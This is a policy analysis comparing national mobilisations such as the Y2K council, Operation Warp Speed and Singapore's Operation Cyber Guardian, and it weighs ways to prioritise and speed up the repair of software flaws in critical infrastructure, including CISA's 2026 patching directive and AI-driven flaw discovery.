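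The council worked mainly through trade bodies that firms already trusted. In electricity, for example, the Energy Department asked the industry's reliability council to survey utilities and track their repairs. Koskinen could not give orders to private firms, and firms paid for their own work. The effort was not entirely voluntary, however, because some regulators could compel the firms they supervised. Bank supervisors set deadlines for testing and sent examiners to check, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required listed companies to report on their preparations.

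Firms needed to know whether their suppliers' products would work, but lawyers advised suppliers to say as little as possible, because a company that called its product ready could be sued if it was wrong. Congress responded in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. If a firm labelled a statement as a readiness disclosure, a customer generally could not use it in court to prove a claim against that firm. The Act also protected firms that made honest mistakes in these statements, but not firms that lied or were reckless.

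The law also gave competitors a limited antitrust exemption so that they could share fixes, and it kept answers to special government surveys out of the public record. It did not protect firms from lawsuits over products that failed. In 1999 Congress passed another law addressing those lawsuits, in part by giving firms time to fix a problem before a customer could sue.

Progress was fairly easy to measure, because a system either handled the new date in a test or did not. By mid-December 1999 federal agencies reported that 99.9% of their most important systems were ready. Figures for private firms came mostly from industry surveys, in which firms assessed themselves. The council watched for failures over the New Year and found few serious ones. The Pentagon temporarily lost the use of a system that processed images from spy satellites, but power, phones and banking kept working. The mobilisation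 ended once the deadline had passed, and the council closed within months.

The Commerce Department estimated that preparing for Y2K cost American government and business about $100 billion, including roughly $8.5 billion that the federal government spent on its own systems. Sceptics say much of this was wasted. Italy and Russia started later and spent far less, yet they also had few serious failures. Defenders answer that those countries depended less on old computers and could use repairs that American companies had already paid for. Late starters also knew by then that some equipment, including most embedded chips, rarely caused trouble.

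The comparison with Italy suggests that many firms spent money checking low-risk equipment, and some used the deadline to justify new computers they wanted anyway. But programmers found real errors in banking and payroll systems, and nobody can know what would have happened at the New Year if those errors had remained. A cyber mobilisation would face the same argument afterwards, because a quiet year could mean either that the repairs worked or that the danger was small.

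Attackers also adapt to repairs, unlike the date error. They look for whatever the defenders have missed, and then for new flaws in what has been repaired. Once a payroll program could handle the year 2000, it stayed fixed, and firms that had not finished their repairs did not attract more errors. Openness now carries a risk that it did not carry in 1998, because a utility that publishes a list of its unrepaired systems gives attackers a list of targets. A modern disclosure law would therefore have to protect secrecy as well as candour. Boards of directors also have no fixed date that forces them to act.

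### Operation Warp Speed: a funded portfolio with guaranteed purchase

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, with a goal of 300 million doses of Covid vaccine, the first available by January 2021. The health and defence departments ran it together. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, was the chief adviser, and Gustave Perna, an Army general, handled operations. The Defense Department signed contracts on the health department's behalf, so the operation could combine scientific judgement with the military's experience of buying and moving supplies.

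A vaccine company normally waits for trial results before it pays for large-scale production, because a failed trial would make the doses worthless. In *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes companies starting production during the trials instead. The government took on part of the financial risk and promised to buy doses, although the contracts included terms meant to limit what it would owe if regulators did not authorise a vaccine.

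Officials backed six vaccines of three different types. Suppose each had a 40% chance of working, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the six chances were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95%. If vaccines of the same type always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 78% with three types and 40% with one. The example shows why officials spread their money across types as well as companies.

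Between March and November 2020 the government agreed to pay an estimated $12.8 billion for developing, making or buying an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). That comes to about $21 a dose, including some of the research. By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion.

Funding also helped the government learn about production. Five of the companies accepted money to develop their vaccines and let officials into their factories to watch for problems. Pfizer took no development money but agreed to sell its first 100 million doses for $19.50 each, and officials told GAO that they had less insight into its production. A government that pays for a utility's repairs could similarly ask to see what condition the utility's network is in.

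Compulsion played a supporting role. Representatives of one vaccine factory told GAO that they had waited four to twelve weeks for items that usually shipped within a week before the pandemic. By December 2020 officials had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine makers. They also sped up visas for foreign technicians, had Army engineers oversee factory expansions, and arranged for 16 Defense Department staff to work as quality controllers at two sites. The vaccine orders also affected other patients. They displaced Horizon Therapeutics' production at a contract manufacturer, and the company ran short of its drug for a serious eye disease.

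The operation produced vaccines faster than anyone had before, but more slowly than it had promised. Regulators authorised two vaccines that were about 95% effective in trials in December 2020, and a third vaccine in February. By the end of January companies had released 63.7 million doses, far short of the goal of 300 million. By 27 March the government had distributed about 181 million, and health workers had given 148 million.

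Some of the problems arose after the doses left the factory. State officials often did not know how many they would receive or when. GAO had recommended a national distribution plan in September 2020. A cyber mobilisation could easily repeat this mistake by paying companies to write patches without checking that small operators have the staff to install them.

The Biden administration dropped the name Operation Warp Speed when it took office in January 2021, but the two departments kept working together under an agreement due to run until 1 May. The contracts had a clear end point because the government knew how many doses it had bought and when they arrived.

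A government cannot take delivery of a secure water system as it can of a vaccine. A guaranteed purchase works best when officials can define the product and test it, as they could with a safer replacement for a common industrial controller. But a controller that passes the test this year may have a newly discovered flaw next year. New variants of the virus posed a similar problem for the vaccine, but attackers, unlike a virus, study a defence and plan ways around it.

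A portfolio also helps only if one success is enough, as in best-shot tasks such as writing a patch. If a service depends on six utilities, and each has the same 40% chance of securing its network, the chance that all six succeed is 0.4%, so it would make no sense to back several utilities and accept that most will fail.

### Operation Cyber Guardian: working inside private networks

A hacking group that security researchers call UNC3886 targeted Singapore's four main telecoms companies, M1, SIMBA Telecom, Singtel and StarHub. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026) says the group got past one company's firewall with a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw nobody has yet patched. It stole a small amount of technical data, probably to help it find its way around the network. In another case it installed rootkits, programs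 that hide an intruder's presence, so defenders had to search whole networks for the group.

The companies noticed the intrusion first and told the telecoms regulator and the cyber agency. Operation Cyber Guardian began in March 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore mounts largest cybersecurity op against UNC3886, more than 100 cyberdefenders activated* (2026). More than 100 defenders from six government bodies took part, including the armed forces' digital service and the internal security department. They worked with company staff to find the intruders, close their entry points and improve monitoring. The government mentioned the attack in July 2025 but kept the details secret until February 2026, to avoid helping the attackers.

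The cyber agency and the regulator coordinated the operation, but the companies still owned their networks. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (Teo, 2026), the minister in charge of cybersecurity attributed the close cooperation largely to a classified doctrine that agencies wrote in 2020. It sets out what public bodies and private firms should each do in an incident. Agencies had rehearsed their plans for several years, but had never before used the doctrine in a real operation.

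The partnership also rested on law and ownership. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 requires owners of critical computer systems to report incidents, and lets investigators direct repairs when a threat is serious enough. Temasek, the state's investment company, is Singtel's largest shareholder. An American company with no such legal duty or state shareholder might take longer to let soldiers and security officers into its network. The state supplied its own staff, but it has not published what the operation cost or how much of the repair bill the companies paid.

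By February 2026 the operation had lasted more than eleven months. In one case the attackers had gained limited access to critical systems, but not enough to disrupt services. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reported no evidence that they had stolen customer records or interrupted anyone's connection. These results are encouraging, but they come from the agency that ran the operation, and a group skilled at hiding its activity may leave little evidence of what it took. Teo said only that the operation had limited the attackers' activities "for now".

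This effort is the only one of the four that is itself cyber defence, against an opponent that changes its methods and tries to return. It has no final delivery, because monitoring continues after the defenders have closed the known ways in. Progress consists of finding intruders and closing access points, and nobody knows how many remain.

Joint operations are hard to scale. Singapore used at least 25 government defenders for each company, and at that ratio, helping 1,000 American operators at once would take at least 25,000 people. Small water companies would need fewer people each than a national telecoms network, but CISA is already short of staff. Joint operations therefore suit a serious attack on a few vital firms. Waiting for an intrusion also lets the attacker choose where the government's experts go, so joint operations cannot replace the ordinary work of repairing thousands of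 networks before anyone attacks them.

### Where the Super Intelligence Force fits

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal work on AI. It is separate from Gold Eagle, the clearing house for software flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries as members.

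The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this started a 120-day period for its work, which puts the deadline for its report around 12 February 2027. The Force asked PCAST, the president's panel of scientists and executives, to assess AI risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and civilian technology with military uses; and the control and accountability of AI models.

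The White House has published few details, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* draws on media reports to describe the charter. The Force is to examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, and recommend how the government should respond. It is also to consider whether the law should require AI developers to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the Force will look for ways to respond better under existing authorities.

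| Effort | Who commands | Who pays | Hold over firms | Measure of progress | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Production Board | A single chairman, in rivalry with the armed services | Mostly the armed services | Contracts, allotments and orders | Munitions output | Victory, after disputes over winding down |
| Year 2000 council | A White House coordinator | Each firm, for its own repairs | Persuasion, legal protection and some regulators' rules | Share of systems that pass a date test | 1 January 2000 |
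| Operation Warp Speed | Health and defence departments | Federal government | Contracts, with some priority ratings | Vaccines authorised and doses delivered | Delivery of the doses |
| Operation Cyber Guardian | Cyber agency and telecoms regulator | State for its own staff; other costs unpublished | A shared doctrine, backed by law | Intruders found and access closed | None so far |
| Super Intelligence Force | Director of national intelligence | No repair fund announced | Outreach and recommendations | A report after 120 days | None announced for the Force itself |

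The Force most resembles the Year 2000 council. It sits close to the president, brings departments together and works by talking to industry. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies among those it will consult. As reported, its charter lets it neither order a company to repair anything nor pay for the work. Some of its members have such powers in their own departments, so the Force could agree on a policy and the defence secretary, for example, could then place the rated orders.

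The Force, however, lacks much of what made the council work. Koskinen had only one job, and he had to fix a known error by a set date. Clayton also runs the country's intelligence agencies, and the Force's remit includes civil liberties, the dangers of too much regulation and keeping America ahead in AI. The Force's deadline is for producing a report rather than completing repairs. None of its four leaders runs an agency that deals day to day with power or water companies, as the agencies behind the council's sector groups did.

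Congress has also not given firms new legal protection for what they tell the Force. A company might hesitate to describe its weaknesses to a group whose vice chair heads the FTC, which can sue companies. If the Force recommends a duty to report breaches, it could also recommend limits on how regulators and private litigants may use the reports, borrowing from the 1998 law. Those limits would encourage fuller reports but make it harder to hold a careless developer to account.

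Two House Democrats criticised the plan in October. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Clayton expects ways of governing AI to emerge through dialogue, and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. But banks and brokers talk to those regulators knowing they can impose penalties, and the Force has no comparable sanction of its own.

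Clayton has one advantage that Nelson lacked, because the Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Byrnes, working from the White House, achieved more than Nelson because other officials knew he spoke for the president. Clayton may need that kind of backing to settle disputes between departments, especially if most of the Defense Production Act lapses on 11 December, two months before his report is due.

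## Deciding what to secure first

Whoever leads a mobilisation has to decide which systems get help first, because engineers, maintenance windows and replacement equipment run out before money does. Congress can vote another billion dollars in a day, but an engineer needs years of experience before a power company will let them change the software on a turbine. If officials spend too quickly, operators may bid against one another for the same engineers. A plant with one planned shutdown a year can replace its controllers only then, even if it has the money to do it sooner.

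### Ranking jobs by the scarcest resource

The basic rule is to rank jobs by how much expected loss each one avoids per unit of whatever is scarcest. When that is engineers' time, the value of a job is:

(reduction in the probability of failure × loss from failure) ÷ engineer-weeks

Suppose officials have 35 engineer-weeks available and three candidates to secure. The figures are invented, and the losses include harm to customers and patients as well as to owners.

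| Job | Cut in yearly chance of failure | Loss from failure | Engineer-weeks | Loss avoided per engineer-week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | 5 percentage points | $1 billion | 25 | $2.0 million |
| Hospital network | 10 percentage points | $150 million | 10 | $1.5 million |
| Substation | 4 percentage points | $300 million | 10 | $1.2 million |

Officials would choose to secure the chip plant and the hospital network, which would use all 35 weeks and prevent an expected $65 million in losses a year.

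Suppose the chip plant draws its power from the substation, and a substation outage would cost the plant $400 million in ruined half-finished chips and lost production. The loss from a substation failure then rises to $700 million, and the value of hardening the substation rises to $2.8 million per engineer-week. The substation moves from last place to first, so the 35 engineer-weeks go to the substation and the chip plant. The hospital, which has its own generators, gets none, although its risk has not changed. If the chip plant also had generators that could keep it running through an outage, the original order would return.

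The ranking also depends on how officials value lives. If the hospital's $150 million leaves out ten expected deaths, adding them at $13 million each, roughly the value the US Transportation Department uses, raises the hospital to $2.8 million per engineer-week, level with the substation. The rule works best when jobs are small. With only 20 engineer-weeks, officials could not finish the chip plant, so they should do the other two jobs regardless of the plant's rank.

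### Lists of operators and functions

Governments have mostly ranked operators by drawing up lists. In 2013 President Obama told the Department of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel Congress had created, proposed a law giving the most important operators extra help and extra duties, but Congress did not pass it. In 2024 President Biden told CISA to keep a non-public list of "systemically important entities", meaning organisations whose failure would spread to others and cause national harm.

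These lists cover only the loss term of the formula. They leave out how likely an attack is and how much a few weeks of engineering would help. An operator may belong on a list and still be a poor place to send the next engineer, because it is already well defended or because the remaining work would take years.

In 2019, CISA published a set of 55 national critical functions, including distributing electricity, supplying water and providing medical care. The set lists services instead of companies, which makes dependencies easier to see, since the substation in the example matters mainly because of what it supplies. But the set does not rank the functions or name their operators, so somebody still has to trace "distribute electricity" to a particular building and the equipment inside it.

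### Which flaws attackers use

Other tools rank flaws, and the most familiar is a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it does to the affected software. Madison Horn, an adviser at a technology supplier, argues in SecurityInfoWatch's *Why Traditional Vulnerability Management Fails in an AI-Enabled Threat Environment* that these scores leave out the consequences for a plant. A moderate flaw in the system engineers use to log in remotely may be more urgent than a severe one on a machine cut off from other networks.

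Since 2021 CISA has also kept a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA adds a flaw only if it has an official identifier, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on dealing with it (CISA, 2026). This leaves far fewer flaws to prioritise. The US database of all publicly known flaws had more than 160,000 entries, according to *BOD 22-01*, the CISA directive that created the catalogue. A later version of the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* listed 1,327.

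The catalogue's weakness is that it lists a flaw only after somebody has been attacked through it. In October 2026 researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind up to 70% of websites. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit them in the hours before the public announcement, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. On 21 October, the day the patch came out, CISA urged everyone to install it, but it did not add the flaws to the catalogue until 26 October.

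The requirement for clear guidance limits the catalogue to flaws that people can fix. This makes it useful for assigning work, but it can cause longer delays and gives an incomplete picture of the danger. In the first week of October, the security firm Volexity saw attackers break into a fully patched Ivanti Connect Secure device, which staff use to reach an office network remotely. One of the flaws they used had no patch by 13 October, and SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list* noted that it was missing from the catalogue. CISA added it on 30 October.

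The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, published by an international association of security teams, uses data on past attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. Operators can fix the flaws with the highest scores first. But an operator with many low-scoring flaws can still face a high chance that attackers will use at least one of them. If 100 flaws each have a 2% chance of being used, and the chances are independent, that combined chance is 87%.

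The scores also describe attacks on all operators rather than on a particular one. A spy agency that saves a flaw for use against a single power company leaves little data for a statistical model to learn from. Neither the scores nor the catalogue measures what would happen if the affected machine failed.

### The June 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026 CISA combined the catalogue with three other tests and attached deadlines. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding operational directive, a type of order that federal civilian agencies must by law obey. It replaced a system built around the catalogue and an older directive on internet-facing systems. An agency now asks four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each machine:

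- Exposure: can untrusted outsiders reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Known exploitation: is the flaw in CISA's catalogue?
- Automation: can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Technical impact: does the flaw give an attacker total control of the software, or access to everything on the system?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every flaw with an official identifier, so an agency only has to work out which of its machines are exposed. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, gives the deadline for all 16 combinations of answers. They reduce to four:

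| Tests met | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Known exploitation alone, or any two except automation with total impact | 14 days |
| Exposure alone, automation alone, or automation with total impact | 60 days |
| None, or total impact alone | The machine's next major upgrade |

If a flaw in the three-day group is in the catalogue and would give an attacker total control, the agency must also look for signs of a break-in. Patching does not remove an intruder, and restarting a machine to install the patch can erase evidence from its memory. The guidance in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* therefore calls for agencies to preserve that evidence within a day of the flaw's listing and finish a report within three days.

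An agency can extend a deadline by taking the affected machine off the internet. If a flaw is not in the catalogue but meets the other three tests, the agency has three days to fix it. Once the machine is disconnected, the flaw meets only the tests for automation and total impact, and the deadline becomes 60 days. This gives agencies a reason to disconnect machines that never needed to be online, which may improve security more than the patch does.

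The tests can also give two flaws in the same product different priorities. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reported that on 30 October CISA listed two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, giving agencies until 2 November to fix one and until 13 November to fix the other. Attackers had used both, along with a third flaw, in a single operation. Fixing one flaw may stop that operation, but scoring flaws one at a time can underrate a flaw that is dangerous mainly in combination with others.

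CISA expects the directive to save work overall. At one large agency it studied, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* that CISA chose a three-day deadline instead of 24 hours because agencies would be able to meet it.

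Others doubt that agencies can meet the deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and told followers he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". Figures from the telecoms company Verizon, which CISA cited, give these doubts some support. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to finish was 43 days. Most of those organisations were under no order to hurry, so the figures show how far normal practice is from three days, not what agencies can do under a deadline. Agencies don't have to meet the full set of deadlines until 7 December 2026, so there is no record of compliance yet.

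Wiley also objects that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws without a patch. The first objection is only partly right, because an unlisted flaw still gets a three-day deadline if it meets the other three tests. The second is harder to answer, as the Ivanti case shows.

More importantly, the four tests leave out what the machine does, so they don't distinguish a server that pays pensions from one that hosts old press releases. Under an older CISA guide, organisations were supposed to weigh the effect on their own work, which takes more judgement and is harder to check. The new tests give up some accuracy so that a hundred agencies can apply them quickly and consistently. That trade-off is probably sensible for office computers, but it would be a poor one for a water plant, where installing a patch can itself interrupt the supply.

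The directive covers federal civilian agencies, so it does not bind water plants. It excludes national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. CISA "strongly encouraged" states, towns and infrastructure operators to follow it, and a day later WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)* (2026) summarised it for water utilities. Some private firms will have to comply because they sell to the government. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December, and agencies must review their contracts with other suppliers.

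### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory's method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, begins with the damage and works back to the computers. It has four steps, which the substation can illustrate:

1. The operator lists the events that would do the most harm and scores them by, for example, the number of people affected, the danger to life and the time to recover. It assumes that a skilled attacker can get in. For the substation, the worst event might be the destruction of a large transformer that takes years to replace.
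2. Engineers map everything that could bring about that event: the cooling fans, the relays that cut the power when something goes wrong, the software behind them, and the suppliers and staff with access.
3. The team plans the attack as an enemy would. It works out what the attacker would need to know, where they would get in and which steps they could not avoid. Here, they would have to stop the fans and also prevent the relays from cutting the power.
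4. Engineers make the event physically impossible where they can. They might fit a simple heat-operated switch, with no software or network connection, that disconnects the transformer before it burns. Where that is impossible, they add ways to detect the attack and recover from it.

The heat switch protects against undiscovered flaws, which no catalogue can list. Steffenson, who manages related research at the laboratory, argues that redesign is becoming better value as the cost of constant monitoring rises. He has a stake in the method, which needs many people who understand both the equipment and the attacker, and such people are the scarcest resource. The method also leaves out the many moderate failures that together might do more harm than the worst one. It suits a few hundred vital sites much better than every town's pumping station.

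### What the ranking rule gets wrong

Nobody knows the probabilities, because although criminals attack often enough to produce statistics, states have rarely tried to destroy a power grid. Officials can often manage without an exact figure by asking how wrong their estimate would have to be to change the decision. In the example with the dependency, the substation stays in first place as long as the work cuts its chance of failure by at least 2.9 percentage points, so experts need not agree on whether the true figure is four or six. If their estimates range from one to eight, the formula cannot determine whether the substation should come first, and it makes more sense to look for cheap ways to prevent the worst outcome.

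Attackers also respond to what defenders do. Suppose an enemy will attack one of the three sites and wants to cause as much damage as possible. An attack on the chip plant has a 15% chance of success and would cause $1 billion in damage if it succeeded, so the expected damage is $150 million. The expected damage is $140 million for the substation (20% of $700 million) and $60 million for the hospital (40% of $150 million), so the attacker chooses the chip plant.

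If officials harden only the substation, which the rule ranks first, they save nothing, because the attacker would have hit the chip plant anyway. If they harden only the chip plant, cutting its chance of failure to 10%, the attacker switches to the substation and expected damage falls by just $10 million. Hardening both reduces expected damage by $38 million, to $112 million, which is about half the saving the formula predicts. Against an attacker who switches targets, officials should harden the most attractive ones together. Criminals who want a ransom may choose the hospital instead, because it is the easiest to break into and the most desperate to reopen.

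Lists also attract lobbying. In 2006 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that a national database of important sites had about 77,000 entries, including a petting zoo and a flea market. Indiana had more entries than New York or California. States supplied many of the entries, and the department used the database to help allocate counter-terrorism grants, so states had good reason to list more sites. The same inflation ruined wartime priority ratings, and a fixed number of places on the list would help to limit it.

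If a place on the list brings duties instead of money, firms will lobby to stay off it. Obama's 2013 order barred officials from listing commercial information technology products. This suited technology companies, but a flaw in one popular product can expose thousands of operators.

Secrecy makes these problems harder to correct. A public list of the most important sites would help attackers choose targets, but outsiders cannot challenge errors or omissions in a secret one, and an operator may not know that its neighbour depends on it. The 2013 order partly addressed this by having officials confidentially tell owners that their sites were listed and letting them ask for reconsideration. Governments could also publish their criteria and the number of sites in each sector, and let a legislative committee inspect the names. CISA can publish its catalogue of flaws with much less risk, because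 attackers already know about the flaws and the catalogue does not show who has the affected machines.

### The largest assets or the smallest operators

One argument for securing the largest assets first is that a failure at a major substation or telecoms exchange affects everyone who relies on it, and an enemy preparing for war will probably look there first. Another is that engineers can reach a few hundred large sites, whereas covering every small one would take far more people. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and even two days at each would keep more than 400 engineers busy for a year, excluding travel.

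CISA's strategy, released in October, prioritises the infrastructure most essential to the country and promises help with a National Risk Register to measure the dangers (The Vanguard USA, *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review*, 2026). The strategy does not identify which of CISA's services will shrink. Large companies can buy replacements for whatever the agency cuts, but a small water utility may have no other source of help.

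The best argument for helping small operators uses the same formula. Suppose a town's water controls are open to the internet behind a default password, and a failure would cost $10 million. An engineer can fix this in two days and cut the yearly chance of failure by ten percentage points. That is worth $2.5 million per engineer-week, more than the work at the chip plant. The plant's owner might also have done that work without public money. If there is an even chance of that, the public value of helping the plant falls by half, to $1 million per engineer-week. But if travel and paperwork stretch the town visit to a full week, its value also falls to $1 million, so a programme for small operators needs to keep visits short.

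The Strategist's *Shared risks, shared advantage* (2025), the text of an Australian speech, proposes that the state help operators who are willing but lack capacity, offer incentives to those who are capable but reluctant, and save enforcement for those with neither capacity nor will. The first two parts allocate public engineers well, since they send them where nobody else will pay for them and leave large companies to use their own. The third is less convincing, because an operator with no engineers cannot obey an order to repair its network until somebody provides them.

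## Finding and fixing software flaws on a national scale

When programmers fix a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, any user can get the fix for free. Governments and AI companies put much of their effort in 2026 into best-shot repairs like this, which one team can make for everybody. Finding flaws became much faster, but it takes several more steps to make a hospital or water plant safer, and most of those steps have not kept up.

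### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In October 2026 Linux developers fixed a flaw in the code that accepts new network connections. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that Linux could release a piece of memory while another part of the processor was still reading it, which gave an attacker elsewhere on the internet a chance to take over the machine. The flaw dated back to a version released in 2016. Removing a flaw like this takes seven steps:

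1. Discovery: a person or an AI model notices something that looks wrong. Xinyang Ge, who works at Anthropic, reported this flaw.
2. Validation: somebody confirms that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it. Anthropic says its Claude model wrote a program that used the flaw to take full control of some servers.
3. Removal of duplicates: somebody checks whether others have reported the same flaw, so that the maintainers, the people who look after the software, do not investigate it twice.
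4. Private disclosure: the finder tells the maintainers and keeps the details secret while they work.
5. Writing a patch: in this case the maintainers changed four lines of code.
6. Distribution: the patch has to reach the versions people actually run. The main Linux project had its fix by mid-October, but most companies get Linux from a distributor, and on 31 October two of the largest, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable.
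7. Installation: each operator tests the patch, installs it and restarts the machine. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the kind of connection Anthropic's program needed, and he saw other people scanning the internet, apparently for the same machines.

Administrators who could not patch yet could turn off the networking feature involved and restart the services that used it. Such workarounds are often available before a patch, and publicising them takes very few resources.

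### The slowest stage sets the rate

Suppose researchers find 10,000 possible flaws a month, experts can validate 3,000, maintainers can patch 1,000, and operators can install 300 patches. (A patch counts as installed once nearly everyone who needs it has it.) The country then closes 300 flaws a month. If AI doubles discovery to 20,000, the country still closes 300, and another 10,000 reports are added to the validation queue each month. Tripling the number of patches would not help either. Doubling installation to 600 would close twice as many flaws, and further increases would help until installation reached 1,000, when patch writing would become the limit.

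Speeding up the early stages can do harm. Reports waiting in a queue may leak, and once a patch is published, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. In this example, maintainers publish 700 patches a month that most operators do not install.

Some flaws are more dangerous than others, which the example ignores. Suppose attackers will use only 100 of the 1,000 flaws that maintainers patch each month. Operators who install 300 patches at random will close about 30 of those 100. If somebody told them which flaws attackers would use, they could close all 100 without installing any more patches. The real proportion of flaws that attackers use is probably below 10%. Microsoft had published more than 4,000 flaws in 2026 by October, according to Hackaday, and only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

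### Discovery is now the easy part

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and others access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could search important software for flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic itself also searches open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Through its Daybreak programme, OpenAI plans to offer defenders models with looser restrictions on hacking tasks.

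In mid-October OpenAI also used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model produced 2,300 candidate flaws, and OpenAI's automated process reproduced 1,700 of them. For 948, it wrote a working program that gave an ordinary user full control of a standard desktop machine. The run used about $1.2 million of computing credits, which Hackaday puts at $1,279 per working program. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has historically paid $20,000 for one. Hackaday's figure excludes the cost of the staff who built the system, and the flaws only help an attacker who already has access to the machine. Even so, the run shows that flaws can now be found much faster than they are being fixed. During its ten days, other contributors patched just over 100 kernel flaws of the same type.

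The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, tested whether AI systems could both find and patch software flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help on real open-source programs in which DARPA had planted flaws. A system scored points for proving that a flaw existed and more for a patch that removed it without breaking the program, with extra credit for speed and accuracy. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them.

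DARPA's contest is good evidence that software can write patches cheaply, but weaker evidence that maintainers will accept them. DARPA judged patches by running tests, whereas a maintainer has to understand the new code, take responsibility for it when something else breaks, and maintain it for years.

### Checking reports and writing patches

Anthropic publishes running totals for its own searches of open-source software. The totals for May and November give a real version of the invented example. The numbers of findings come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The other totals come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) for May and from Anthropic's dashboard for November.

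| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 37,966 | about 2,800 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | about 650 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | about 100 |

At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to work through the reports they already have. That estimate may be too high, because many of the reports are recent and maintainers will decide that some need no repair. The table also leaves out any flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners have found and quietly fixed in their own products. But it doesn't show whether operators have installed the patches, so the number of flaws they have closed must be lower than the number patched.

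VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to definitions. Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which a patch has appeared since it reported them, whether or not the maintainer replied, but its detailed ledger lists only 217 as "fixed". The larger number is the better measure of patches written. VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This could equally mean that the repairs came in time, an ambiguity that also arose in the argument over Y2K.

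By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings, about 17%, and judged 94.2% of those to be genuine. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", according to Cornelißen, and has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. In October it began offering projects the option of receiving unreviewed reports, and it sent nearly 5,000 that way. This shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the review work to the maintainers.

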